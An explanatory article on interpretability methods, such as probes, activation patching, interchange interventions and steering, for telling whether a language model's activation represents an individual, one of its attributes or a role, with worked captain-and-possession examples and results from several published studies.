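# Interventional Tests of Whether an Activation Represents an Entity, a Part or a Role

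## Activations, the three readings and the interventions that test them

Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internals, often want to know what a particular activation represents. Suppose one responds whenever a text mentions "Ann, the captain". It may represent Ann, something about Ann such as her name, or the captaincy, which somebody else could hold. Recording the activation over many texts can narrow the choice, but it cannot show which of these the model relies on. In an interventional test, the experimenter changes the activation during a run and compares the resulting output with what each hypothesis predicts.

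### Where activations sit in a model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer, the dominant design for language models, in which every layer adds to the vector it receives:

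state after a layer = state before it + output of attention + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. By the middle layers, the vector at the word "captain" can therefore contain much information from the word "Ann", so an activation's position does not reliably indicate its content.

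One vector also carries many things. Single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and a direction that controls a behaviour need not be the only representation of it. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers can push a model towards or away from refusing requests along one direction in the residual stream, but other structures that matter for refusal may remain undiscovered. So any claim about what an activation represents is a claim about a site, meaning a layer, a token position and, where relevant, a subspace (a chosen set of directions within the vector).

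### Entity, part and role

The entity reading holds that the activation stands for a particular individual, whatever role she holds. If Ann retires as commander and Bob replaces her, the activation still appears for Ann. The part reading holds that it stands for one component or aspect of her. If that aspect is her name, a different woman called Ann would produce the same activation; if it is her nationality, any Norwegian would. The role reading holds that it stands for a role that different individuals can fill, so it appears for Bob once he takes command.

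The sentence "Ann, the captain, is from Norway" mentions a person, her name, her nationality and her role. An activation that tracks any one of these will respond to the sentence, and more sentences about the same Ann in the same job won't show which one it tracks. More than one reading can also be true at the same site, with one direction representing the name and another the role.

"Part" can mean a part, or aspect, of the thing represented, such as Ann's name, or a part of the activation, such as a subspace. These need not correspond. A whole vector may encode nothing about Ann except her name, and a small subspace may be enough to identify Ann as an individual. If swapping a subspace changes the output, the result shows that this part of the activation affects the output, but not whether it represents a part of Ann.

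"Role" also has several meanings. Ann may be the second person named in a list, or the agent of a verb, as she is in "Ann thanked Bob". She may hold an office such as captain, which lasts across sentences until the text changes it, or she may be the current speaker in a conversation, a role that can change at every turn. Ann can be second in the list, the agent and the captain while Bob is speaking, so evidence that a site carries one of these roles is no evidence about the others. A model also has to track who has which attribute or role in the text, a link that researchers call binding.

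### Decoding information and using it

A common way to look for such information is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as who the captain is, from the activation alone. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable from that site, but the model may never use it there.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that decodable activations may not affect a model's answer, and that activations can affect the answer even when they are only weakly decodable. They tested an image model that they had fine-tuned to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly decodable from the same patches, yet replacing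 their activations could change the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers attention no longer carries information from the objects to the token that produces the answer.

Language models show a similar gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split a probe for truth into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. Yet removing the probe-only features moved the probe's score almost five times as far as removing the shared ones. The probe-only features had some effect on the answers, but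 an experimenter who measured only the probe's score would have wrongly ranked them above the shared features.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) study a case closer to Ann in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, using texts that assign an attribute to each of several entities. On trials where the model gpt-oss-20B output the wrong attribute, a probe still decoded the right one 73 per cent of the time. They warn against concluding that the model lost the information on its way to the output, since its scores for the candidate answers may still contain it even when the wrong candidate scores highest. A probe result like this doesn't show where the model's computation went wrong.

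### Activation patching

To find out what a model uses, one has to change something and see what follows. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run, the base run, with the activation at the same site in another, the source run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the question of how a model knows where a landmark is:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (base) and "The Louvre is in" (source).
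2. Choose a site.
3. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation there.
4. Run it on the base prompt, overwrite the activation at that site with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched base run.
6. Repeat for the other sites of interest.

A shift towards "Paris" means that the site carries something that differs between the prompts and that later layers use. The experimenter chooses this difference. Using the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source tests for the language of the prompt, while patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." tests for which attribute the model should recall. The patch cannot detect anything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one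 about Joe Biden will miss any component that responds only to "political leader", since both prompts activate it. Likewise, a patch between "Ann, the captain" and "Bob, the captain" cannot locate a representation of the role of captain.

The direction of the patch determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. If the source run shows the correct behaviour and the base run has an input that spoils it, recovery after the patch shows that the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the base run. If the runs are swapped, failure after the patch shows that the state it replaced was necessary. Ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros or an average, is a less precise test of necessity.

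Neither result implies the other. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still spoiled, while spoiling A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A works and spoiling A does no harm. Restoring a late site can also work without revealing the earlier components it depends on. In a hypothetical circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. This shows that the neuron's state is enough from that point on, even though the head was needed to produce it.

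Tests of necessity are also complicated by backup components, which in some models take over when the usual component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If removing a state does little harm, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats evidence for a mechanism as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

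### Interchange interventions

If ablating a site stops a model from naming the captain's country, the failure does not distinguish between the three readings, because all three predict it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation can establish whether a model uses a concept, but not how. To test how, their framework predicts the exact output that should result from replacing one value with another.

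The prediction comes from a high-level causal model, which is a small algorithm with named variables, proposed as a description of what the network computes. An alignment maps each variable to a site in the network. The experimenter swaps the variable's value in the algorithm, swaps the activation at the matching site in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Terminology varies, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat "interchange intervention" as another name for patching. It is useful, though, to reserve the term for patches whose results a stated causal model predicts in advance.

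In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get a sum, S1, and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 3, 5, with output 9, and the source input is 4, 5, 6, with output 15. S1 is 9 in the source run, and using that value in the base run of the hypothesized algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. If the experimenter copies the activation that supposedly holds S1 from the source run into the base run and the network also outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test. An activation with no influence would have left the output at 9, and one that carried the final sum would have changed it to 15.

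If the algorithm and the network agree on every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand for which this holds exactly. It judges whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal, and its two halves correspond to the two intermediate comparisons. In trained networks, agreement is usually partial, and the variable may occupy a subspace that the experimenter has to search for.

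The usual measure of partial agreement is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the predicted output ÷ all swaps

In an invented example, each base text states that Ann is from Norway, Bob from Chile, Eve from Kenya and Dan from Japan, names one of them as captain, and asks for the captain's country. The source texts list the same people in the same order but say they are from Italy, Egypt, India and Peru. The high-level causal model has one intermediate variable, the captain, and looks up that person's country in the base text. After a swap, it therefore predicts the country that the base text gives for the source text's captain.

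| Swap | Captain in base | Captain in source | Predicted output | Network's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Bob | Chile | Chile | yes |
| 2 | Ann | Eve | Kenya | Kenya | yes |
| 3 | Bob | Ann | Norway | Norway | yes |
| 4 | Bob | Dan | Japan | Peru | no |
| 5 | Eve | Dan | Japan | Japan | yes |
| 6 | Eve | Bob | Chile | Kenya | no |
| 7 | Dan | Ann | Norway | Japan | no |
| 8 | Ann | Ann | Norway | Norway | yes |
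| 9 | Bob | Bob | Chile | Chile | yes |
| 10 | Eve | Eve | Kenya | Kenya | yes |

Seven of the ten outputs match, so IIA is 0.7. In swaps 8 to 10 the captain is the same in both texts, so the predicted output is the unpatched answer, and a site with no influence would still score 0.3 across the ten swaps. On the seven swaps that change the captain, the score is 4 out of 7, or 0.57. Of the three misses, the output in swap 4 was the source text's answer, while the patch had no visible effect in swaps 6 and 7.

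Geiger and colleagues define IIA over a probability distribution of interventions, so a score must be interpreted relative to the chosen swaps. IIA is still a stricter test than ordinary accuracy, since a network can answer every unpatched question correctly and fail many swaps. But even a perfect score can be consistent with more than one causal model. In the invented set, Bob is always second in the list, so a site that encoded "second" would pass exactly the same swaps as a site that encoded Bob.

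### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation and lets the run continue. The vector might be the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, or a direction taken from a probe, and the experimenter also chooses how strongly to apply it. Unlike patching, which inserts an activation the model produced on some input, steering may produce an activation that no input would.

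A successful interchange analysis also gives some control over the model, but control by steering does not reveal how the model normally reaches its answers. Geiger and colleagues consider an activation that has the same value for every possible input. The model cannot use it to tell inputs apart, and patching it does nothing, because the replacement is identical to the original. Adding a large vector to it may still change the output.

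Ravulapalli and Chadha report a strong effect of this sort in the last training checkpoint they tested of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. For each wrong answer, they steered the activation along a probe's direction towards the correct attribute, using a vector half as long as the activation. This repaired 241 of 271 errors, while a vector of the same length in a random direction repaired 21, so the size of the push alone does not explain the effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their repair experiments do not show whether the unsteered model uses the same direction when it answers correctly.

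## How to build a test on which the readings disagree

The claim that an activation stands for Ann predicts what a patch will do only when combined with a rule for how later layers get from Ann to an answer. The experimenter therefore turns each reading into a high-level causal model with one stored variable, whose value the patch replaces, and one rule for using that value. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses such models to compare rival accounts of how language models retrieve items from a list.

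The test can use a text that lists several people with their roles and possessions, describes one of them by role, and ends with a question about that person. In the entity model, the variable is an individual, and the rule is to find that individual in the base text and answer from what the text states about them. In the role model, the variable is a role, and the rule is to find whoever holds it in the base text and answer from what the text states about them. In a part model, the variable might be only a name, and the rule is to output that name if the question is about a name and otherwise answer from the base text's own description.

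### What a discriminating pair requires

A discriminating pair is a base and a source for which these models predict different outputs after the patch. Each prediction must also differ from the base run's unpatched answer, since otherwise a site with no influence would confirm the reading that predicts that answer. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) meets this condition by using only pairs whose predicted output differs from the original.

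The source run's own answer must also differ from the answer each reading predicts. A late activation may already contain the finished answer, and patching it makes the model repeat that answer, however the earlier layers computed it. If a reading predicts the same word, the experimenter cannot tell whether the prediction succeeded or the patch only copied the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for one of their three accounts and resolve it with a further experiment.

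### A worked illustration

Both texts in this example are invented.

The base prompt is "The captain is Ann, who owns a kite. The doctor is Ben, who owns a drum. The baker is Cem, who owns a flute. This person is the baker."

Source: "The captain is Ben, who owns a lamp. The doctor is Ann, who owns a rope. The baker is Cem, who owns a lens. This person is the captain."

The experimenter saves the activation at the last word of the source, "captain", and writes it over the activation at the last word of the base, "baker", in the same layer. The base text then continues with either "This person owns a" or "This person's name is". Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the saved activation cannot depend on which continuation follows, and the same patch can be used with both.

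Under the entity reading, the patch replaces Cem with Ben. In the base text Ben is the doctor and owns a drum, so the answers should be "drum" and "Ben". Under the role reading, the patch replaces the baker with the captain. The captain in the base text is Ann, so the answers should be "kite" and "Ann".

If the site supplies only a name, the model will output "Ben" for the second question but still "flute" for the first. This is possible because information about "baker" can still reach later words from the layers below the patch. If the site already holds the finished answer about possessions, the model will output "lamp", an object that is not in the base text.

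| Hypothesis | What the patch brings in | "This person owns a" | "This person's name is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | nothing the model uses | flute | Cem |
| Entity | the individual Ben | drum | Ben |
| Role | the role of captain | kite | Ann |
| Name only | the name "Ben" | flute | Ben |
| Copied answer | the answer "lamp" | lamp | Cem, or Ben if the site also holds that answer |

The test needs both questions, because each hypothesis predicts a different combination of answers. If the experimenter asks only about possessions, "flute" fits both a site with no effect and a site that supplies only a name. If the experimenter asks only for the name, "Ben" fits both the entity reading and the name-only reading. "Ben" is also the source run's own answer, so it could be a copy.

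Now suppose that Ann is still the captain in the source. On the entity reading, the intervention brings in Ann. On the role reading, it brings in the captain, who is Ann in the base text too. Both readings therefore predict "kite" and "Ann". Further questions about the person won't help, because both readings predict answers about Ann. A perfect score on a thousand such pairs would show that the site matters but would not help decide between the entity and role readings.

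Even the original pair cannot distinguish an entity from a name used to look up facts about that entity. The name-only model covers only a name that the language model repeats when asked for it. If a site stored "Ben" and the language model used that name to look up his possessions, the answers would be "drum" and "Ben", as they are under the entity reading, because only the name connects the Ben of one text with the Ben of the other.

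### Crossing occupants with roles

The original pair separates entity from role because Ben is captain in one text and doctor in the other. A crossed design does this systematically by putting every person in every role across the texts. With three people and three roles, there are six possible assignments.

Heimersheim and Nanda vary the names and their order in a sentence that is common in interpretability research: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The expected completion is "Mary". A site that influences this answer might store the recipient's name or her position in the order of mention, which is second. Two of the source sentences in the table come from their guide, and the third is added here to complete the crossing of name and position.

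| Source sentence | Recipient in the source | Output if the site stores the name | Output if the site stores the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John, mentioned first | John | John |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John, mentioned second | John | Mary |
| Mary and John … John gave | Mary, mentioned first | Mary | John |

If the source changes both the name and the place, the readings predict the same answer. If it changes only one, they disagree, but one reading always predicts "Mary", the unpatched answer. This is unavoidable with two people, because there are only two names and the test needs three different outputs, one for each reading and one for the unpatched answer. In general, if each of *k* rival readings picks out somebody in the base text, that text needs at least *k* + 1 people. The main illustration in *Mixing Mechanisms* has four, so its three predictions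 all differ from the unpatched answer.

By this count, the captain example needs one more person. It has enough people for the entity and role readings, but "role" can also mean a place in the list, and the captain comes first in both texts. A site that stored "first in the list" would therefore give "kite" and "Ann", just as a site that stored the captaincy would. Moving Ben within the source doesn't help. If he comes second, list position predicts "drum", the same answer as the entity reading. If he comes third, it predicts "flute", which is also the answer if the intervention has no effect.

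Adding a fourth person to each text solves this problem. Suppose the base text also lists Eve, the pilot, who owns a bell, in fourth place, and the source text lists four people with Ben, the captain, last. The list-position hypothesis then predicts "bell" and "Eve", and no other hypothesis does. The experimenter can also keep three people and vary their order from pair to pair. The role reading then predicts "kite" every time, while the list-position prediction changes with the order.

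*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a way to see why crossing matters. It models an activation as a combination of fillers (occupants), each bound to a role. If two sentences differ only in their subject, their activations should differ only in the filler bound to the subject role:

difference = (Ann bound to subject) − (Ben bound to subject)

A patch between these sentences changes a filler and its role together. Even if the patch works, it does not show whether the same activation would represent Ann if she were the object of the verb. To test that, the experimenter needs texts in which Ann is the object.

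The same approach works outside stories about people. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions by patching activations from the original prompt into runs on two kinds of altered prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct answer and one that changes its content. The symbol is like a role that any content can fill. If a single altered prompt changed both, patching would not show whether a component tracks the symbol or the content.

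The wording needs to vary too. In the lowest layers, the activation at "captain" is little more than the word itself, so patching it has nearly the same effect as changing the last word of the base text to "captain". That change alone will make the model answer "kite" and "Ann". A source that ends with "This person commands the ship" gives a stricter test, because its last word is not the name of a role. If the patch still produces "kite" and "Ann", the site carries information about the captaincy that does not depend on the word "captain".

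### Testing what should stay the same

A reading also predicts which answers a patch should not change. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when a search for components ignores these predictions, in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. They searched the 1,640 attention heads and MLPs of LLaMA-13B, a language model, for those that fetch the value of a variable *x* when the model solves a short arithmetic problem containing *x* and *y*.

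They used two tests. In the value test, the source problem had a different value of *x*, and the patched model was supposed to give the source problem's answer. In the invariance test, the source problem had a different operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, and the patched model's answer was supposed to stay the same. A component that only fetches *x* should pass both, since the value of *x* does not depend on the operation applied to it.

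An automatic search using only the value test selected ten components. On new problems, patching them passed the value test 93 per cent of the time but the invariance test only 11 per cent of the time. A search using both tests also selected ten components, and patching these passed the value test 84 per cent of the time and the invariance test 82 per cent. The value-only search selected late MLPs, which Davies and colleagues think may write the finished result. That would explain its scores, because the target in the value test is the source run's own answer, so a copied result passes easily.

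The components from the combined search were mostly attention heads in the middle of the model. They also worked on problems involving multiplication, which the search had not used, scoring 84 per cent on the value test and 91 per cent on the invariance test. The test set had only 90 examples, and a response counted as correct if its first digit was right. Even so, a difference between 11 and 82 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

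For the captain example, this is a reason to ask about more than possessions and names. A third question, "This person's job is", should produce "doctor" under the entity reading, "captain" under the role reading and "baker" under the name-only reading. It would be a poor question on its own, since "captain" is also the source run's answer, but it adds a check on the other two questions.

### Counting every kind of output

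Suppose the role reading predicts the output correctly on 60 of 100 pairs at each of three sites. At the first site, the other 40 outputs are "flute" and "Cem", so the patch had no visible effect on those pairs. At the second, they are "drum" and "Ben", which suggests that the site carries information about the individual as well as the role. At the third, they are unrelated words, and the patch may be damaging the run. IIA is 0.6 at all three sites, so distinguishing these cases requires a count of each kind of output.

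The answers to the two questions also have to be counted as pairs, because different pairings can produce the same totals for each question. For example, half of the patched runs might give "drum" and half "flute", while half give "Ben" and half "Cem". If "drum" always occurs with "Ben", half of the results fit the entity reading and the other half show no effect. If "drum" always occurs with "Cem", half of the results fit the name-only reading and the other half fit none of the hypotheses.

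It helps to include some control pairs in which the source also describes Cem, the baker, but gives him a different possession. The entity and role readings both predict no change here. If the model answers with the source's object, it is copying, and if it answers with something unrelated, the patch itself is doing harm. (Steering experiments need a similar control, with a vector of the same strength.)

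An average can also hide which inputs a reading works for. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, therefore map which swaps succeed and which fail. They first discard inputs that the model answers wrongly without any patch, so that a failed swap doesn't just reflect a failure at the task. They then link two inputs if swapping the activation in both directions gives the output that a candidate causal model predicts, and search for groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are linked.

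One of their candidates was the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves an item from a list of ten by its position. Only 24 per cent of all pairs had links, but this average obscures a difference between positions. The hypothesis held mainly when the question concerned one of the first three positions or the last, and failed mainly for the six in between. A rule based on this division picked out a set of new inputs with an IIA of 90 per cent.

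But scores within a group need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues also examined a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that a training procedure had selected to carry a city's language. Its IIA was 14.3 per cent on new examples, but about 98 per cent when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. When the cities share a language, the predicted output is the same as the unpatched one, so a subspace with no influence would score just as well. Swaps between cities with different languages are the informative ones, and these mostly failed.

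Another of their experiments shows how a site that represents a part can appear to represent the whole. They trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and found a site that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The interventions worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals C, so a site that carried only C would appear to carry the final answer. Repeating the analysis at other sites recovered the intermediate value "A and B" and then A.

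### Finding candidate readings with input swap graphs

Li and colleagues' method needs a candidate causal model, and the experimenter may not have thought of the right one. An input swap graph can suggest candidates. To build one, the experimenter chooses one component and about a hundred inputs. For every ordered pair of inputs, the model runs on one input while the component takes the activation it would have had on the other. If neither swap changes the output much, the graph links the two inputs. The experimenter then looks for groups of linked inputs and asks what the members of each group have in common.

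The captain texts would suit this method. There are six ways to assign three people to three roles, six orders in which to list them and three people to describe, which makes 108 inputs and 11,556 ordered pairs. Each text should have its own set of objects. If the question is about possessions, the possible results are:

- A site that stores the individual gives three groups of 36 texts, one for each person described, whatever that person's role.
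- A site that stores the role also gives three groups of 36, but now all the descriptions of a captain belong together, whoever the captain is.
- A site that stores list position gives three groups of 36 according to where the person appears in the list.
- A site that stores a finished answer gives no groups, because no two texts share an object.
- A site with no effect gives a single group of 108.

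The groups have different members only because the texts cross people, roles and positions. If Ann were the captain in every text, the group for Ann and the group for the captain would be the same. The experimenter also needs a separate graph for each question. A site that supplies only a name would look as if it had no effect in the graph for possessions, but would sort the texts by person in the graph for names.

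Swap graphs can reveal readings that nobody planned to test. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the graph for one attention head grouped sentences like the one about John and Mary by the gender of the person giving the object. The task doesn't require gender, so an experimenter comparing only names with positions would probably have missed it. Gender is a part reading because many people share it.

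Two inputs can be linked even if their values at the site differ, because the output can stay the same by coincidence. If Ann and Ben both own kites, swapping one for the other leaves the possession answer unchanged even at a site that distinguishes them. A swap can also change the output in only one direction. In a program that multiplies *a* by *b*, replacing *b* has no effect when *a* is zero, but the reverse swap may change the result. Comparing the model's full set of output probabilities, instead of only its top answer, makes coincidences less likely. So does restricting the texts to a few people and roles, because each true group is then large compared with the stray links.

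The groups also don't test a reading's most specific prediction. They show that two descriptions of a captain are interchangeable, but not that swapping a captain into a text about a baker produces the captain's kite. Testing that requires an interchange intervention between groups, on texts that weren't used to build the graph. Similarly, for patching in general, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when exploring what a component tracks, and a wide range of prompts that varies every variable in the hypothesis when trying to confirm it.

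## Swapping the occupant while the role stays fixed, and the reverse

In the captain example, Bob can replace Ann as captain, which changes the occupant of the role, or Ann can become the doctor, which changes the role she occupies. If an activation carries separable information about occupant and role, an experimenter should be able to make either change inside the model without making the other. Researchers first did something like this in 2022, in a small model and with one type of sentence. They later moved to larger models, and then studied what a model's internal label for a role consists of.

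### The repeated name and its position in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model scored the indirect object, here "Mary", above the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads in late layers copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Four heads in slightly earlier layers, called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), reduce the copying heads' attention to the repeated name.

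The four heads could steer the copying heads away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name, so that the copying heads avoid it wherever it appears, or they could pass on the position of its first mention, so that the copying heads avoid that position whichever name fills it. Both lead to "Mary" in the original sentence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the four heads' output from source sentences that varied the repeated name and its position independently, and patched it into the original run. The sentences in this table illustrate their six conditions.

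| Source sentence | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Score for "Mary" minus score for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | John | second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul gave | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul gave | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
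| Mary and John … Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and a positive difference means that "Mary" is still ahead. A simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7 per cent of the unpatched difference:

difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

"Place" is 1 if the source has the original place and −1 if it has the other place. "Name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name.

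The four heads therefore carry both a part (the name) and a role (the place), and the place has more than twice the effect. When the two conflict, as in the third and fourth rows, the answer follows the place. The last row alone would have shown a complete reversal without revealing that two signals caused it. The unrelated names also help because these sentences mention too few people, and an unrelated name removes the name signal without pointing to anyone else in the text.

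"Place" could still mean position in the text, the order of the names, or the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Adding words before the sentence left the difference almost unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the heads do not rely on position relative to the start of the text. Wang and colleagues expect the signal to reflect mostly the distance, but the added words preserved both distance and order, so this test cannot distinguish them. They say they do not have a complete answer.

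The place signal comes from a group of earlier heads that are active at the second "John". Patching these heads with a different place reduced the score difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them with a different name in the same place had less than 8 per cent of that effect. These heads supply a pointer, which is information about where to find something rather than the thing itself.

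This evidence comes from one small model on one narrow task. As in the captain example, the experiment also cannot distinguish whether the activation represents an individual or a name.

### Replacing a person or a country

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses texts that give each person a property. In its main task, CAPITALS, a typical text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to associate Bob with Thailand and Alice with France, and recall that Bangkok is Thailand's capital. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B.

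Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that the model gives Alice and France one internal label, which they call a binding ID, and Bob and Thailand another. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches his. On this account, the activations at "Alice" contain two things that matter for the answer: who she is and which label she has.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at a name or a country, in every layer, with those from another text. For names, they included the next token, since it also carried binding information. Normally, the replacement would also change the activations at later words, because attention would carry the new information forward. They prevented this by freezing the rest of the text's activations at their original values, so that only the processing of the question could change. The experiment therefore tests what the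 model has stored at each word and how it uses that information, but not how it came to store it.

Suppose the source text says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Egypt. The hypothesis predicts the following results:

- If Carol's activations replace Alice's, a question about Carol should produce "Paris".
- If Italy's activations replace France's, a question about Alice should produce "Rome".
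- If both replacements are made, a question about Carol should produce "Rome", and a question about Alice should have no clear answer.

The measured scores matched these predictions, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. The first prediction best separates the hypotheses. If the activations at "Carol" already contained her country, Italy, the answer would have been "Rome". Instead, Carol takes Alice's place and gets the country that the base text gives Alice.

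Models do not always store information this way. In a multiple-choice task, the instruction-tuned model Tulu-13B was given the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", while the source text had the letters swapped. Copying the activations at the end of "Negative" and at the space after it changed almost all of the answers. Under the hypothesis, the copy should have had no effect, because those tokens are the same in both texts and would have had the same binding ID. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that in this task the activation at the option contains its letter directly.

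### Switching the label and keeping the person

Replacing Alice with Carol changes the occupant while the role stays fixed. For the reverse, the experimenter needs to change the label and leave Alice alone. Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the two are simply added together:

activations at a name = vector for the person + binding vector for the label

activations at a country = vector for the country + binding vector for the label

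They averaged the activations at the first name over many texts, did the same for the second name, and subtracted one average from the other. Because the names varied at random, the person vectors should cancel, leaving the difference between the two binding vectors. They calculated a separate difference for countries.

In a mean intervention, they add this difference to the activations at the first name and subtract it from those at the second. If the assumption is right, this swaps Alice's and Bob's labels but leaves their identities unchanged. The table gives the share of questions the model still answered according to the original text. The last two columns show the results for vectors of the same length in random directions.

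| Binding vectors switched | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | | |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy here is how often the model chooses the correct city out of the two, after correcting for any general preference for one of them. A model that could no longer tell the pairs apart would score about 0.5, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently chose the other person's city.

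The double switch is the most informative condition. A single switch shows that the added vectors reverse the answers, but they might do so by disturbing the activations in some way that happens to favour the wrong city. Two such disturbances would have no particular reason to cancel. If the model matches labels, however, the two switches must cancel, because Alice and France then have the second label and Bob and Thailand have the first, so each person again matches the original country. The return to 0.97 and 0.99 therefore supports the claim that the answer depends on whether the labels at two different words agree. It also shows that the intervention does little damage, since the model answers almost as well after both switches as before.

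The labels contain little information specific to the task. Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding vectors from CAPITALS texts with three people and replaced them with vectors estimated on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.80 with vectors from texts about which fruit somebody likes and 0.71 with vectors from texts about coloured shapes. It was 0.88 with the task's own vectors and 0.31, about chance, with random vectors.

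Vectors other than the exact ones the model normally uses can also work as labels. In LLaMA-13B, various combinations of binding vectors worked as long as the two pairs received sufficiently different ones. When the two labels were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. The labels therefore look more like points on a continuous scale than a set of unrelated tags.

### Position, order of introduction or an arbitrary tag

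Alice comes before Bob both in token position and in order of introduction, so the label could be either of these, or an arbitrary tag that the model assigns to the first pair. The double switch gives the same result in all three cases.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the effect of position directly. LLaMA applies information about token positions when it computes attention, so an experimenter can change a word's apparent position without changing its activation. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Swapping those of the two countries had a small effect, but it raised the score of whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias rather than part of binding.

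This makes it unlikely that the model finds the matching country by its position when it reads the question. But the activations were computed before the words were moved, so they could already have contained "first" or "second". So the test doesn't show whether the activations contain a place in the order or an arbitrary tag.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that Llama-2-7B encodes the order of items in a list. They gave the model lists of seven items in boxes, such as one starting "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", each followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers, the activations at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence lay along a direction that followed the order of the boxes in the list. Dai and colleagues call this information the ordering ID.

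Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. One list contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Without the intervention the answer was "coffee", and one to six steps produced "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". They attribute the repeated "map" and the missing "coat" to each place occupying a range of values, so that a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over another. Averaged over many lists, each item's score tended to peak at about the number of steps that matched its place. Arbitrary tags would not be expected to lie in the same order as the list.

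Order also differs from token position. Adding phrases such as "I will find out that" before the list moves every box to a later token without changing their order. The activation's value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the added phrase. Dai and colleagues also repeated a sentence within the text so that boxes at different places in the order had the same token position, and the activations were still arranged by order.

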